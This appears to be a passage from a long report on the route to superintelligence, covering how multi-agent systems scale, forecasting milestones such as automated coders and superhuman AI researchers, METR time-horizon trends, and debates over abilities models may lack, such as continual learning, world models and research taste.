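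Re-exploration is work that agents repeat because they do not share what they have found, and alignment is the work of making their results fit together. Suppose three subtasks take ten minutes each and a fourth takes 30. One agent needs an hour, while four agents working in parallel need 45 minutes if re-exploration and alignment add 15 minutes. If they add more than 30 minutes, one agent is quicker. No number of agents can finish before the 30-minute subtask is done.

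### Why identical copies may add little

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so asking more of them may bring little new information. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of agents = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the actual number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. With a correlation of 0.1, thirty agents are equivalent to about eight independent ones, and an unlimited number are equivalent to only ten. With a correlation of 0.85, thirty agents are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

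Bertalanič and Fortuna tested groups of up to thirty agents, mostly small open models. When the agents debated, thirty copies of a model were worth about 1.2 agents on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on hard arithmetic problems. Copies that only reconsidered their own answers were worth about six on the arithmetic problems. Showing them answers to unrelated questions worked just as well, which suggests that the benefit people attribute to debate comes mainly from a second attempt. Mixing models from three developers raised the limit from 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the arithmetic. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) likewise found that mixed groups improve for longer before their gains diminish, but only if the agents find different correct ways to reason.

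These results are weaker evidence against large groups than they seem. Agents count as redundant even when they agree on the right answer, and one model in the study was right 87 per cent of the time on its own. The agents also all answered the same short questions, so they had no work to divide.

### How results change with the number of agents

On longer tasks, the benefit of adding agents depends largely on whether the work can be split. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 arrangements of agents with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, agents under a coordinator scored 81 per cent higher than a single agent. On planning in a game, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of group scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. Groups also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent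 succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. Independent agents amplified errors 17-fold, while agents under a coordinator that checked their work amplified them about fourfold. Because the budget was fixed, adding an agent left less computing power for each of the others, so the study is better evidence about how to divide a budget than about what a larger one would achieve.

Several experiments in 2026 found that the largest group of agents was not always the best. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested one to seven agents on computer-terminal tasks. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate group size, and groups consistently solved fewer than half of the tasks they solved at least once. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), larger groups usually did better on research tasks, but five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents overtook seven after about five tasks as they learned from experience.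 In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li (2026) used copies of one model that worked in turn, and attributes the decline in larger groups to coordination overhead. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in software projects, the number of tokens each agent uses falls as the first agents join and then rises again.

An experiment with about 100 agents suggests a way round this problem. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that 20 agents working separately, with only the best result counting, achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the gain from about 100. Agents in several small teams kept improving for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra one raised the teams' score by 1.27 per cent and the separate agents' score by 0.64 per cent. With 100 agents, the best division into smaller teams outperformed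 both one big team and 100 individuals. At equal cost, teams of ten small models also overtook agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model.

*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that do AI research, combines their number N and their working time t in one formula:

score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The constants α, β and γ are fitted to results. If β is 1, going from 10 agents to 20 raises g by 27 per cent, but going from 100 to 200 raises it by only 15 per cent. The formula is useful for deciding whether to add agents or time, but it is not evidence that enough agents would solve everything, because its designers chose a form that approaches 100 as the number of agents grows.

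### Large runs in mathematics

The largest groups have worked on mathematics. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents found the proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work for one agent. The run shows that a very large group can produce a major result within days, despite the losses found in smaller experiments.

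It is less clear how much the group's size contributed, since nobody can tell how many of the 10,000 agents were necessary without similar runs by 100 or 1,000. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

Mathematics suits large groups of AI agents unusually well. Agents can try many approaches at once, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so thousands of failed attempts do little harm as long as one succeeds. A group that designs a drug or a government policy has no such check, and a mistake by one agent can mislead the rest.

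Large numbers of agents can also work on separate problems, which requires almost no coordination. Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. DeepMind's definition of ASI is harder to meet this way, because its test is a single very large problem.

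## Milestones on the way to superintelligence

Definitions of ASI describe an end point and give little help in judging how close AI has come to it, so researchers have defined earlier milestones. One series, from the AI Futures Project, tracks AI's ability to do AI research. In this series, AI first takes over a company's programming and then the rest of its research, and the automated researchers then build systems that surpass people at everything else.

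Two other scales do not include AI research. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors, scores systems on ten mental abilities and adds up the scores.

| Ladder | Steps | Prerequisites | Signs of progress only |
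|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder (AC), Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR), Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), ASI | Coding and research taste, for full automation of AI research | Time horizon, labour uplift, AI companies' revenue |
| *Levels of AGI* | Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso, Superhuman | The same standard across a wide range of tasks | Superhuman skill in one field |
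| *A Definition of AGI* | A score from 0 to 100 per cent | All ten abilities at the level of a well-educated adult | A high total with one ability missing |

Some of these requirements hold by definition. A SAR must also be an AC, and any ASI would outdo the top experts. But the claim that a SAR would soon lead to TED-AI is a prediction and could be wrong.

### Automated Coder

An automated coder (AC) is an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The test compares two imagined versions of a present-day company. The first has human programmers and no AI for coding. The second has the AI and no programmers, and may use 5 per cent of its computing power to run the AI. If the second company progresses as fast as the first, the AI is an AC. It may be slower than people at some of the coding work if it is faster at the rest, but it must be able to do all of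 it. An AI that writes nearly all of a company's code might still fail the test, because work could stall without people to specify and correct what the AI does.

Companies are unlikely to dismiss their programmers to test whether AI can replace them, so the evidence has to be indirect. The AI Futures Project extrapolates METR's time horizon and guesses how long a horizon an automated coder (AC) would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered in December 2025 whether a horizon of one month at 80 per cent success would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, or just over ten doublings. Reaching it would take about three more years if horizons double every 3.6 months, and about six more if they double every seven months.

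The people whose times define the horizon also know less about the project than a company's experienced staff would, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An experienced employee would finish many of the same tasks sooner, so an AI with a one-week horizon may replace much less than a week of that employee's work.

Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate how much AI increases engineers' productivity in coding, if someone measured it well every six months. That would show, for example, when AI made every engineer ten times as productive. Self-reports are a poor substitute, because an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

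### Superhuman AI Researcher

Automating coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but someone still has to choose them and interpret the results. A SAR automates these tasks too. Under the December 2025 test, its research taste must match what a present-day company would have if all its human researchers were as good as its best one. It gets 1 per cent of the company's computing power for this work. The AC gets more because people currently spend more labour on coding than on choosing experiments.

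Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company has roughly reached SAR when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This looks like a higher bar than the 2025 wording, since the world's best researchers are presumably better than the best at one company.

The AI Futures Project expects an AC to help bring about a SAR, because a company that can program experiments faster can run more of them. But experimental compute limits how much this helps, since programming faster achieves little when there aren't enough chips to run the experiments. The time from an AC to a SAR also depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, and on how fast it improves after that.

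Research taste is much harder to test than coding. In the model, it determines how much a company gains from each experiment, so a direct test would give people and AI the same computing budget and compare what they achieved. Such a test would be slow, and luck would affect the result. Kokotajlo offers a tenfold speedup in coding as a rough substitute, because with his settings AI reaches the taste of a median researcher at an AI company at about the same time. He finds this timing plausible, but it comes from the model and nobody has measured it.

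### From automated research to superintelligence

The next milestone, the SIAR, has a precise definition and no practical test. With ability measured in standard deviations from the median researcher at the company, it requires:

SIAR − top researcher = 2 × (top researcher − median researcher)

Suppose the top researcher is one in a thousand, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. A SIAR would have to be about 9.3 standard deviations above the median, a level that roughly one researcher in 100 billion billion would reach. No real population is that large, so the definition relies on hypothetical researchers drawn from parallel Earths. In practice, anyone claiming to have built a SIAR would have to base the claim on how fast its research went.

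For TED-AI, the comparison shifts from AI companies to the whole economy. The group's short definition is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the detailed test, the system has the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and must then be able to automate 95 per cent of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

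Read literally, the test is easier to meet than the definition, because a system could fill most jobs by working as well as the people who hold them now, few of whom are top experts. It is also the easiest test on the ladder to check in part, because employers can give an AI real work and compare the results with their staff's. But employers may take years to replace anyone, so employment figures could lag well behind the technology.

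To count as ASI, the system must do the same 95 per cent of jobs and beat the best human at them by the margin in the group's definition of ASI. That margin depends on the median professional, and the median would change with the number and quality of people in each profession. To avoid this, the test uses the median that would result if everyone who took the SAT, an American university admissions exam, had trained for the job.

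The group expects automated researchers to improve AI until it passes these last two tests, but its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly. Getting from SAR to ASI takes months in some simulations, while in others self-improvement slows down too much and reaching ASI requires more computing power.

### How the ladder changed after *AI 2027*

The ladder first appeared with *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the story goes from automated coding to automated research to superintelligence in about a year. Its first milestone was the Superhuman Coder, which was much harder to reach than an AC. It had to be as productive as a company with 30 copies of every programmer, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. For a company with 100 programmers, that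 means matching 3,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed, whereas an AC has to match only the original 100.

The original SAR definition had the same two multipliers. The December 2025 version dropped them and separated research taste from coding, which the older definition had combined. A forecaster could therefore expect an AC years before a Superhuman Coder without having changed their view of the technology.

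The group also changed how it forecasts the milestones. In 2025 it estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened that time to allow for help from AI. The newer model simulates coding, research taste and computing power together, and the milestones are points along the resulting curve. The older forecast of automated coding left out experimental compute, which in the newer model limits progress even when labour is plentiful.

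The emphasis has also shifted to more advanced milestones. In April 2025, the headline forecast was for the Superhuman Coder, and that December it was for the AC. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were focusing on SAR, which they then expected in 2027.

### Ladders of general ability

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, defines five levels of AI performance above "no AI". An Emerging system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so an AI that writes English is compared with fluent writers of English. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold was already Superhuman in its one field, but the paper rated the ChatGPT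 of 2023 as only Emerging among general systems.

Genewein and colleagues equate their definition of AGI with the Competent level. They place ASI above the highest level, Superhuman, because an ASI has to outperform large organisations rather than just individuals. A system that matches but does not exceed human experts in every domain falls between their AGI and ASI.

Rating an AI system at a single level hides how uneven its abilities are, a problem that Morris and colleagues discussed in a 2026 paper. If a system is at the 99th percentile on half the tasks and the 20th on the rest, its level depends mainly on which tasks the examiner includes and how many the system is allowed to fail.

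*A Definition of AGI* keeps the abilities apart. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten of them from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of the components of human intelligence, and gave each a tenth of the marks:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed.

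"A Definition of AGI", a 2025 paper, scores AI models against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, with 100 per cent representing AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

Because the score for each ability is capped, this scale cannot measure progress beyond the human level. GPT-5 already had all ten marks for mathematics, so the proofs that AI found in 2026 would not raise a later model's score. The total can also mislead below the human level. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 per cent and still be badly impaired if the missing 10 per cent were long-term memory, much like a person with amnesia.

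### The latest time horizons

The time horizon is the most common measure of progress towards the lower steps of the AI Futures ladder. According to Lifland, when the group began writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long, multi-step tasks.

Time horizons have grown faster than most forecasters expected. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, recounts predicting in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier.

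The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound was more than twice the length of METR's longest task, since METR noted in March that none of its tasks took people more than 30 hours. To locate a 50 per cent horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve. Kokotajlo points out that a model that improves on one group of tasks can even end up with a shorter horizon, because the improvement changes the slope of the whole curve.

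In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR judged the advance roughly in line with the trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

METR's November 2026 update used longer tasks and gave a newer figure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year. At this rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 40 hours by August, so the new figure fits the trend. It also equals Cotra's 80th percentile.

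Adding long tasks still leaves uncertainty about how long people need for them. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts as well as successful ones raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. ErnestScribbler and Kokotajlo worry that the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled. If so, the long tasks would take an average professional longer than METR's figures, and horizons have been growing faster than measured.

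Other evidence suggests slower progress on reliable work. METR says the 50 and 80 per cent horizons follow very similar trends, but readers discussing *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 article on the faster trend, thought the 80 per cent horizon had returned to its older, slower growth after OpenAI's o3 model. This matters for the AI Futures forecasts because they use the 80 per cent figure. Naam found that the 80 per cent horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 114 times as long as Google's.

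Horizons also differ greatly by field. In January 2026, METR reported that they were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only three to eight minutes in screen work. Many remote jobs consist largely of such work, so software horizons are better evidence of how far away an AC is than of how far away TED-AI is.

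### Where AI stood in late 2026

The best evidence suggests that AI had not reached SAR. In June, METR doubted that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had chosen poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In a later summary, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because it did well on a task about training a small language model quickly. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the text, but METR approved the final version.

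Lifland and colleagues also placed SAR in the future, but their model suggests it was close. They kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. In the median of these simulations, AI's research taste already equalled a median researcher's in September 2026.

This does not fit easily with METR's direct tests of judgment, in which its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Those tests covered only a few kinds of research and used public models, which may be weaker than the ones Anthropic uses internally. The tests are still better evidence about taste than the simulations, which only infer it from the speed of progress, using a model under which the observed acceleration had less than a 4 per cent chance.

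It is harder to say whether any company has an AC, because good results on coding tasks do not show how the company would fare without programmers. TED-AI is clearly further away, as the models' failure to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee suggests. On the general ladders, Genewein and colleagues consider current models too uneven to count as AGI, which puts the models below the Competent level. The scores in *A Definition of AGI* are more than a year old, and GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models.

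### Whether the order is necessary

AI could in principle automate AI research without being generally capable. A SAR has to write code and choose experiments for an AI company, but it does not need to understand contract law or run a hospital. AI research is done mostly on computers, and many of its results are numbers that a program can check, so developers can train models for it more easily than for most professions.

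A SAR might lack some of the abilities that *A Definition of AGI* requires, such as long-term memory. Kokotajlo considers continual learning and learning from few examples the most plausible weaknesses of current methods, but he is not sure that automated research requires either. A company could give its agents huge collections of files to consult, retrain them regularly and combine what thousands of them learn on the job. Larger versions of today's systems might then do nearly all AI research and later find ways to add the missing abilities.

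The objection is that research taste may require general ability. It depends on judging work that is hard to check, which models did badly in METR's tests. Newsroom America relays MIT Technology Review's view that the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work of this kind. If it carries over well, AI could automate research while still being weak in other fields. If it doesn't, giving AI good research taste may require improving its judgment much more broadly, and SAR and TED-AI could arrive close together.

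AGI could also arrive before AI that can do AI research. The median person cannot do AI research, so a system could meet DeepMind's definition of AGI without being able to do it either. Even the TED-AI test allows this, because it leaves out 5 per cent of remote jobs and AI researchers hold far fewer than that. Passing that test without being able to do AI research would be strange, though, because a system that could learn nearly every other remote job in three months, including most programming, would probably have much of what AI research requires.

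ASI also does not strictly require a SAR. Scaling and new methods are separate routes to ASI, and human researchers could pursue both with AI as an assistant. The AI Futures ladder is faster because AI takes over the research, but if AI never developed good enough research taste, people could keep choosing the experiments themselves.

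## Abilities that present AI systems may lack

A model's parameters stop changing when its training ends, so everyone who uses it afterwards gets the same network. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's way of building AI can't reach even AGI without new ingredients. Some of these would be additions to the large pretrained network, such as a better memory. Others would replace the network's basic design or the procedure that trains it. Researchers disagree about which kind is needed for each ability they consider missing.

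### Learning from experience

A new employee is slow on the first day and much better after six months, because the brain keeps changing as it works. A language model has to rely on its context, the text it can process at one time, and whatever it works out there is lost when the session ends. Retraining the model after every job can ruin old skills, because the same parameters serve thousands of skills and are changed to fit the new data. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting. Using a longer context takes much more computation. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, compares each piece of text with all the others, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

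Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview that language models are fundamentally flawed because they imitate what people have written, whereas an intelligent system should pursue a goal and keep learning from the results of its own actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the same year that models generalise far worse than people do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do the job of his video editor.

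Developers already use several additions to get round the problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, orders them by how long the improvement lasts. When a model revises its own answer, the benefit ends with the task. Test-time training adjusts the parameters while the model is in use, and its effects last for a session. Changes to the scaffold, such as a growing library of notes and reusable skills, can last indefinitely. Newer network designs such as Mamba also make long contexts easier to process, because the computation they need grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But the survey also describes "scientific amnesia" in automated research, where agents' behaviour improves from one project to the next but they accumulate no knowledge of method. So far, the additions have improved systems' access to stored information more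 than their ability to learn new skills.

Some companies want to replace transformers. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviews the head of Pathway, who has an obvious commercial interest in the idea because her company is trying to replace them with models that learn from experience.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) suggests measuring progress by how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Patel reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store in 2027. Even then, AI would lack people's ability to learn a game with little practice if it needed thousands of hours for each one.

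### Models of the physical world

A world model predicts what will happen next, especially as a result of the system's own actions. A robot with a good world model can compare the predicted results of several movements before making one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2025 that language models fail to build stable models of even simple worlds, citing the fact that a chatbot can recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves.

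Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In October 2026, he argued that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most real-world events are much harder to predict. He gave the example that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). In late November, he repeated that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence (IT之家, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026).

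LeCun has supported this view for years with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has received:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes

That is roughly as much data as all the text in a large language model's training set. However, much of the raw data in this calculation is repetitive, and children born blind develop normal intelligence without visual input. The teenager has also had sixteen years of seeing and moving before those few hours at the wheel.

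AMI Labs uses a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). A model that predicts a video pixel by pixel wastes computation on unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf. LeCun's design converts each scene into a compact list of numbers and learns to predict the next list from the current one, so it can ignore such details.

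Early results are mixed. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports a study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero say that a small model represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested a related method, training video models on representations that are easier to predict. The method helped both model sizes tested on scenes unlike those in the training data, but on familiar kinds of scene it had mixed effects on the smaller model and harmed the larger one.

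Making existing models larger does not reliably improve their vision either. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined cases where a larger model did worse than a smaller one from the same family on questions about images, and had both models reason step by step. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the larger model still did worse in 40 of 95 cases. On MMMU, which depends more on knowledge, that was true of only 8 of 105. Reasoning in words seems to help much less when the model has misread the picture.

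World models may nevertheless supplement present AI systems. Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, proposed in October that developers combine them with existing models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. He cited a study in which robots succeeded at 70 per cent of their tasks, according to *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026).

### Decisions under uncertainty

To decide well, an agent has to distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance, because it can remove only the second kind. Suppose a bet pays $10 for correctly calling the next toss of a coin. If the coin is fair, a practice toss is worthless. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, a call made without a practice toss is still a 50 per cent guess, but one practice toss makes the call certain and is therefore worth $5. Genewein and colleagues point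 out that training text does not label the two kinds of uncertainty. They see this as a cause of hallucinations, in which a model outputs a guess as if it were a fact.

Another problem arises when a model learns to act from records of what other people did. Suppose a doctor sees an infection on a scan and prescribes an antibiotic, but the record leaves out the scan. A model that learns from such records will treat a prescription as a sign of infection. If the model then prescribes the drug, it may take its own choice as evidence that the patient is infected. Genewein and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

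Reinforcement learning is a natural remedy because the model acts for itself and is trained on the consequences. Newer models have improved on all these problems, but Genewein and colleagues say that models still struggle with decisions in interactive settings, and they leave open whether additions will be enough. Models are also poor at finding their own mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite research in which language models without outside feedback largely failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made their answers worse. Nearly all the new systems in the survey therefore use an external check, such as running the code. This is effective, but only for tasks that have a reliable check.

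### Research taste

Chen and colleagues divide the problem of choosing research directions into judging whether a finished result is good and deciding what is worth checking in the first place. Better checking tools can help an AI system with the first part, but they can't do the second for it.

Reinforcement learning has difficulty teaching research taste because the reward can arrive far too late. In an interview with Patel, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was worthwhile. In AI research, however, many experiments on small models finish within hours or days, so a developer can let a model choose such experiments and reward it when they lead to an improvement. Models' taste in quick experiments should therefore improve sooner than their taste in research programmes that last decades.

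In METR's direct tests of judgment, AI systems showed little sign of taste. The physicist Mario Krenn, whose AI programs have discovered new set-ups for physics experiments, co-wrote a 2026 proposal to study how the traits of successful researchers could carry over to machines.

### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind study, argues that AI may be unable to form new concepts. People formed concepts such as force by observing and handling the world, and then named them. A model learns these concepts from human writing and can recombine them very well. In Lerchner's view, computation alone cannot discover a new basic concept, because that takes an agent that experiences the world and translates it into symbols. If he is right, a model could far exceed people in speed and memory but still be limited to the basic concepts people already have. Genewein and colleagues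 call this possible limit the abstraction barrier and treat it as a hypothesis.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate this possible limitation with a thought experiment. A modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. The model would have no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

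A model that did so would refute the claim. Patel proposes a similar test, which measures how fast an AI that has seen only texts up to 1700 can work out general relativity. His version is slightly easier because those texts include Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687. Either test would be hard to carry out, since far less text survives from that period than a modern model needs, and a later editor's footnote could reveal the answer.

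Failure would prove much less, because nobody alive in 1680 could have derived general relativity either. Physicists first needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and measurements. A fairer test would be to give a large group of agents some instruments and let them experiment. An AI could also refute the claim in present-day science if it formed, from raw measurements, a concept no person had thought of and used it to make better predictions. The judges would have to agree in advance on what counts as new, or defenders of the barrier could dismiss any discovery as a recombination of old ideas.

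Some systems are partial counterexamples. DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed people at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games, and AlphaEvolve has found algorithms that go beyond its training data. But in both cases, people defined the problem and how to score it.

Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of agents might reach ASI despite the barrier. But the agents would have to test new concepts against physical reality, so AI might progress no faster than experimental science.

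### The mathematics of 2026

LeCun said in October that outside mathematics and software, AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those are large exceptions. OpenAI's agents had already solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem, and in November Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with Anthropic's model Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

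These results show that a model trained on human writing can go beyond what people already know, since mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. They are weaker evidence about the abilities AI systems may lack, because mathematics depends little on most of them. A proof about prime numbers requires no knowledge of how objects move, and a computer check removes most of the uncertainty about whether the proof is right. The Navier–Stokes run lasted only 88 hours, so the agents didn't need to learn over months as an employee does.

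Neither result tests research taste, because people had posed both problems long before. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof may contain a new concept, but checking its steps by computer can't show whether it does. If mathematicians find one and use it elsewhere, that would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier.

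### Solving problems and asking good questions

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026) that automating proof would not end human mathematics. Computers took over calculation in the twentieth century and then much of the routine work of solving equations. Ord sees proof as the next stage and thinks that asking the right questions and opening new fields are deeper kinds of work that lie beyond it.

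A machine cannot find good questions by trying every possibility. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are nearly 8 × 10^28 strings of just 17 symbols, and a machine that dealt with a million a second would need over two million billion years to go through them. Mathematicians somehow find important questions without considering more than a tiny fraction of the unimportant ones. Ord also expresses the value of a question in bits:

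information in a yes/no question = information in the answered statement − 1 bit

If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question already contains 199 of them, and the proof supplies only the last, which specifies whether the statement or its negation is true. This count measures the theorem's length, not the difficulty of proving it, and mathematicians have sought that last bit for the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years.

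Ord finds very little evidence either way about whether AI can create new fields of mathematics, which give mathematicians the concepts to ask new kinds of question. His examples include the geometries of curved space, higher dimensions and fractals. Someone could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Researchers have no good benchmark for asking questions, so developers have no good reward for training the skill. But Ord's standard is very high, and an AI could fall short of it and still outdo nearly every mathematician who has ever lived.

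Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, and that AI research needs this ability even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a long list of proved conjectures may add little to that understanding. AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, and they can use a method without a theory of why it works. AI's persistence and ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields would therefore be very valuable in AI research. This argument is part of his case for expecting superintelligence by 2030.

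His example is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many earlier networks read a text one word at a time, so each calculation depended on the one before, and information from early words tended to fade. Researchers had already improved these networks with attention, which lets a network draw directly on any part of the text. The transformer kept attention but dropped the word-by-word reading, so chips could process all the words of a training text at once. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. *You Could've Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial that would rebuild the design step by step from very simple language models.

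Some progress in AI comes from trial and error with little theory behind it. Morris (2026), in *Zen and the Art of AI Research*, quotes a paper in which Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, offers no explanation for the success of some later network designs and attributes it to "divine benevolence".

But inventing the transformer looks easier in hindsight. Anyone who rebuilds it today knows which parts to keep, whereas a researcher in 2015 had more possible combinations than they could test at full scale. Choosing among them took research taste, unless the researcher could run enough experiments to make up for lacking it. New designs may also matter less than the example suggests. Patel describes a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better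 designs did. He adds that the data improved mainly through better filtering and methods of generating text, which is ordinary work for AI researchers.

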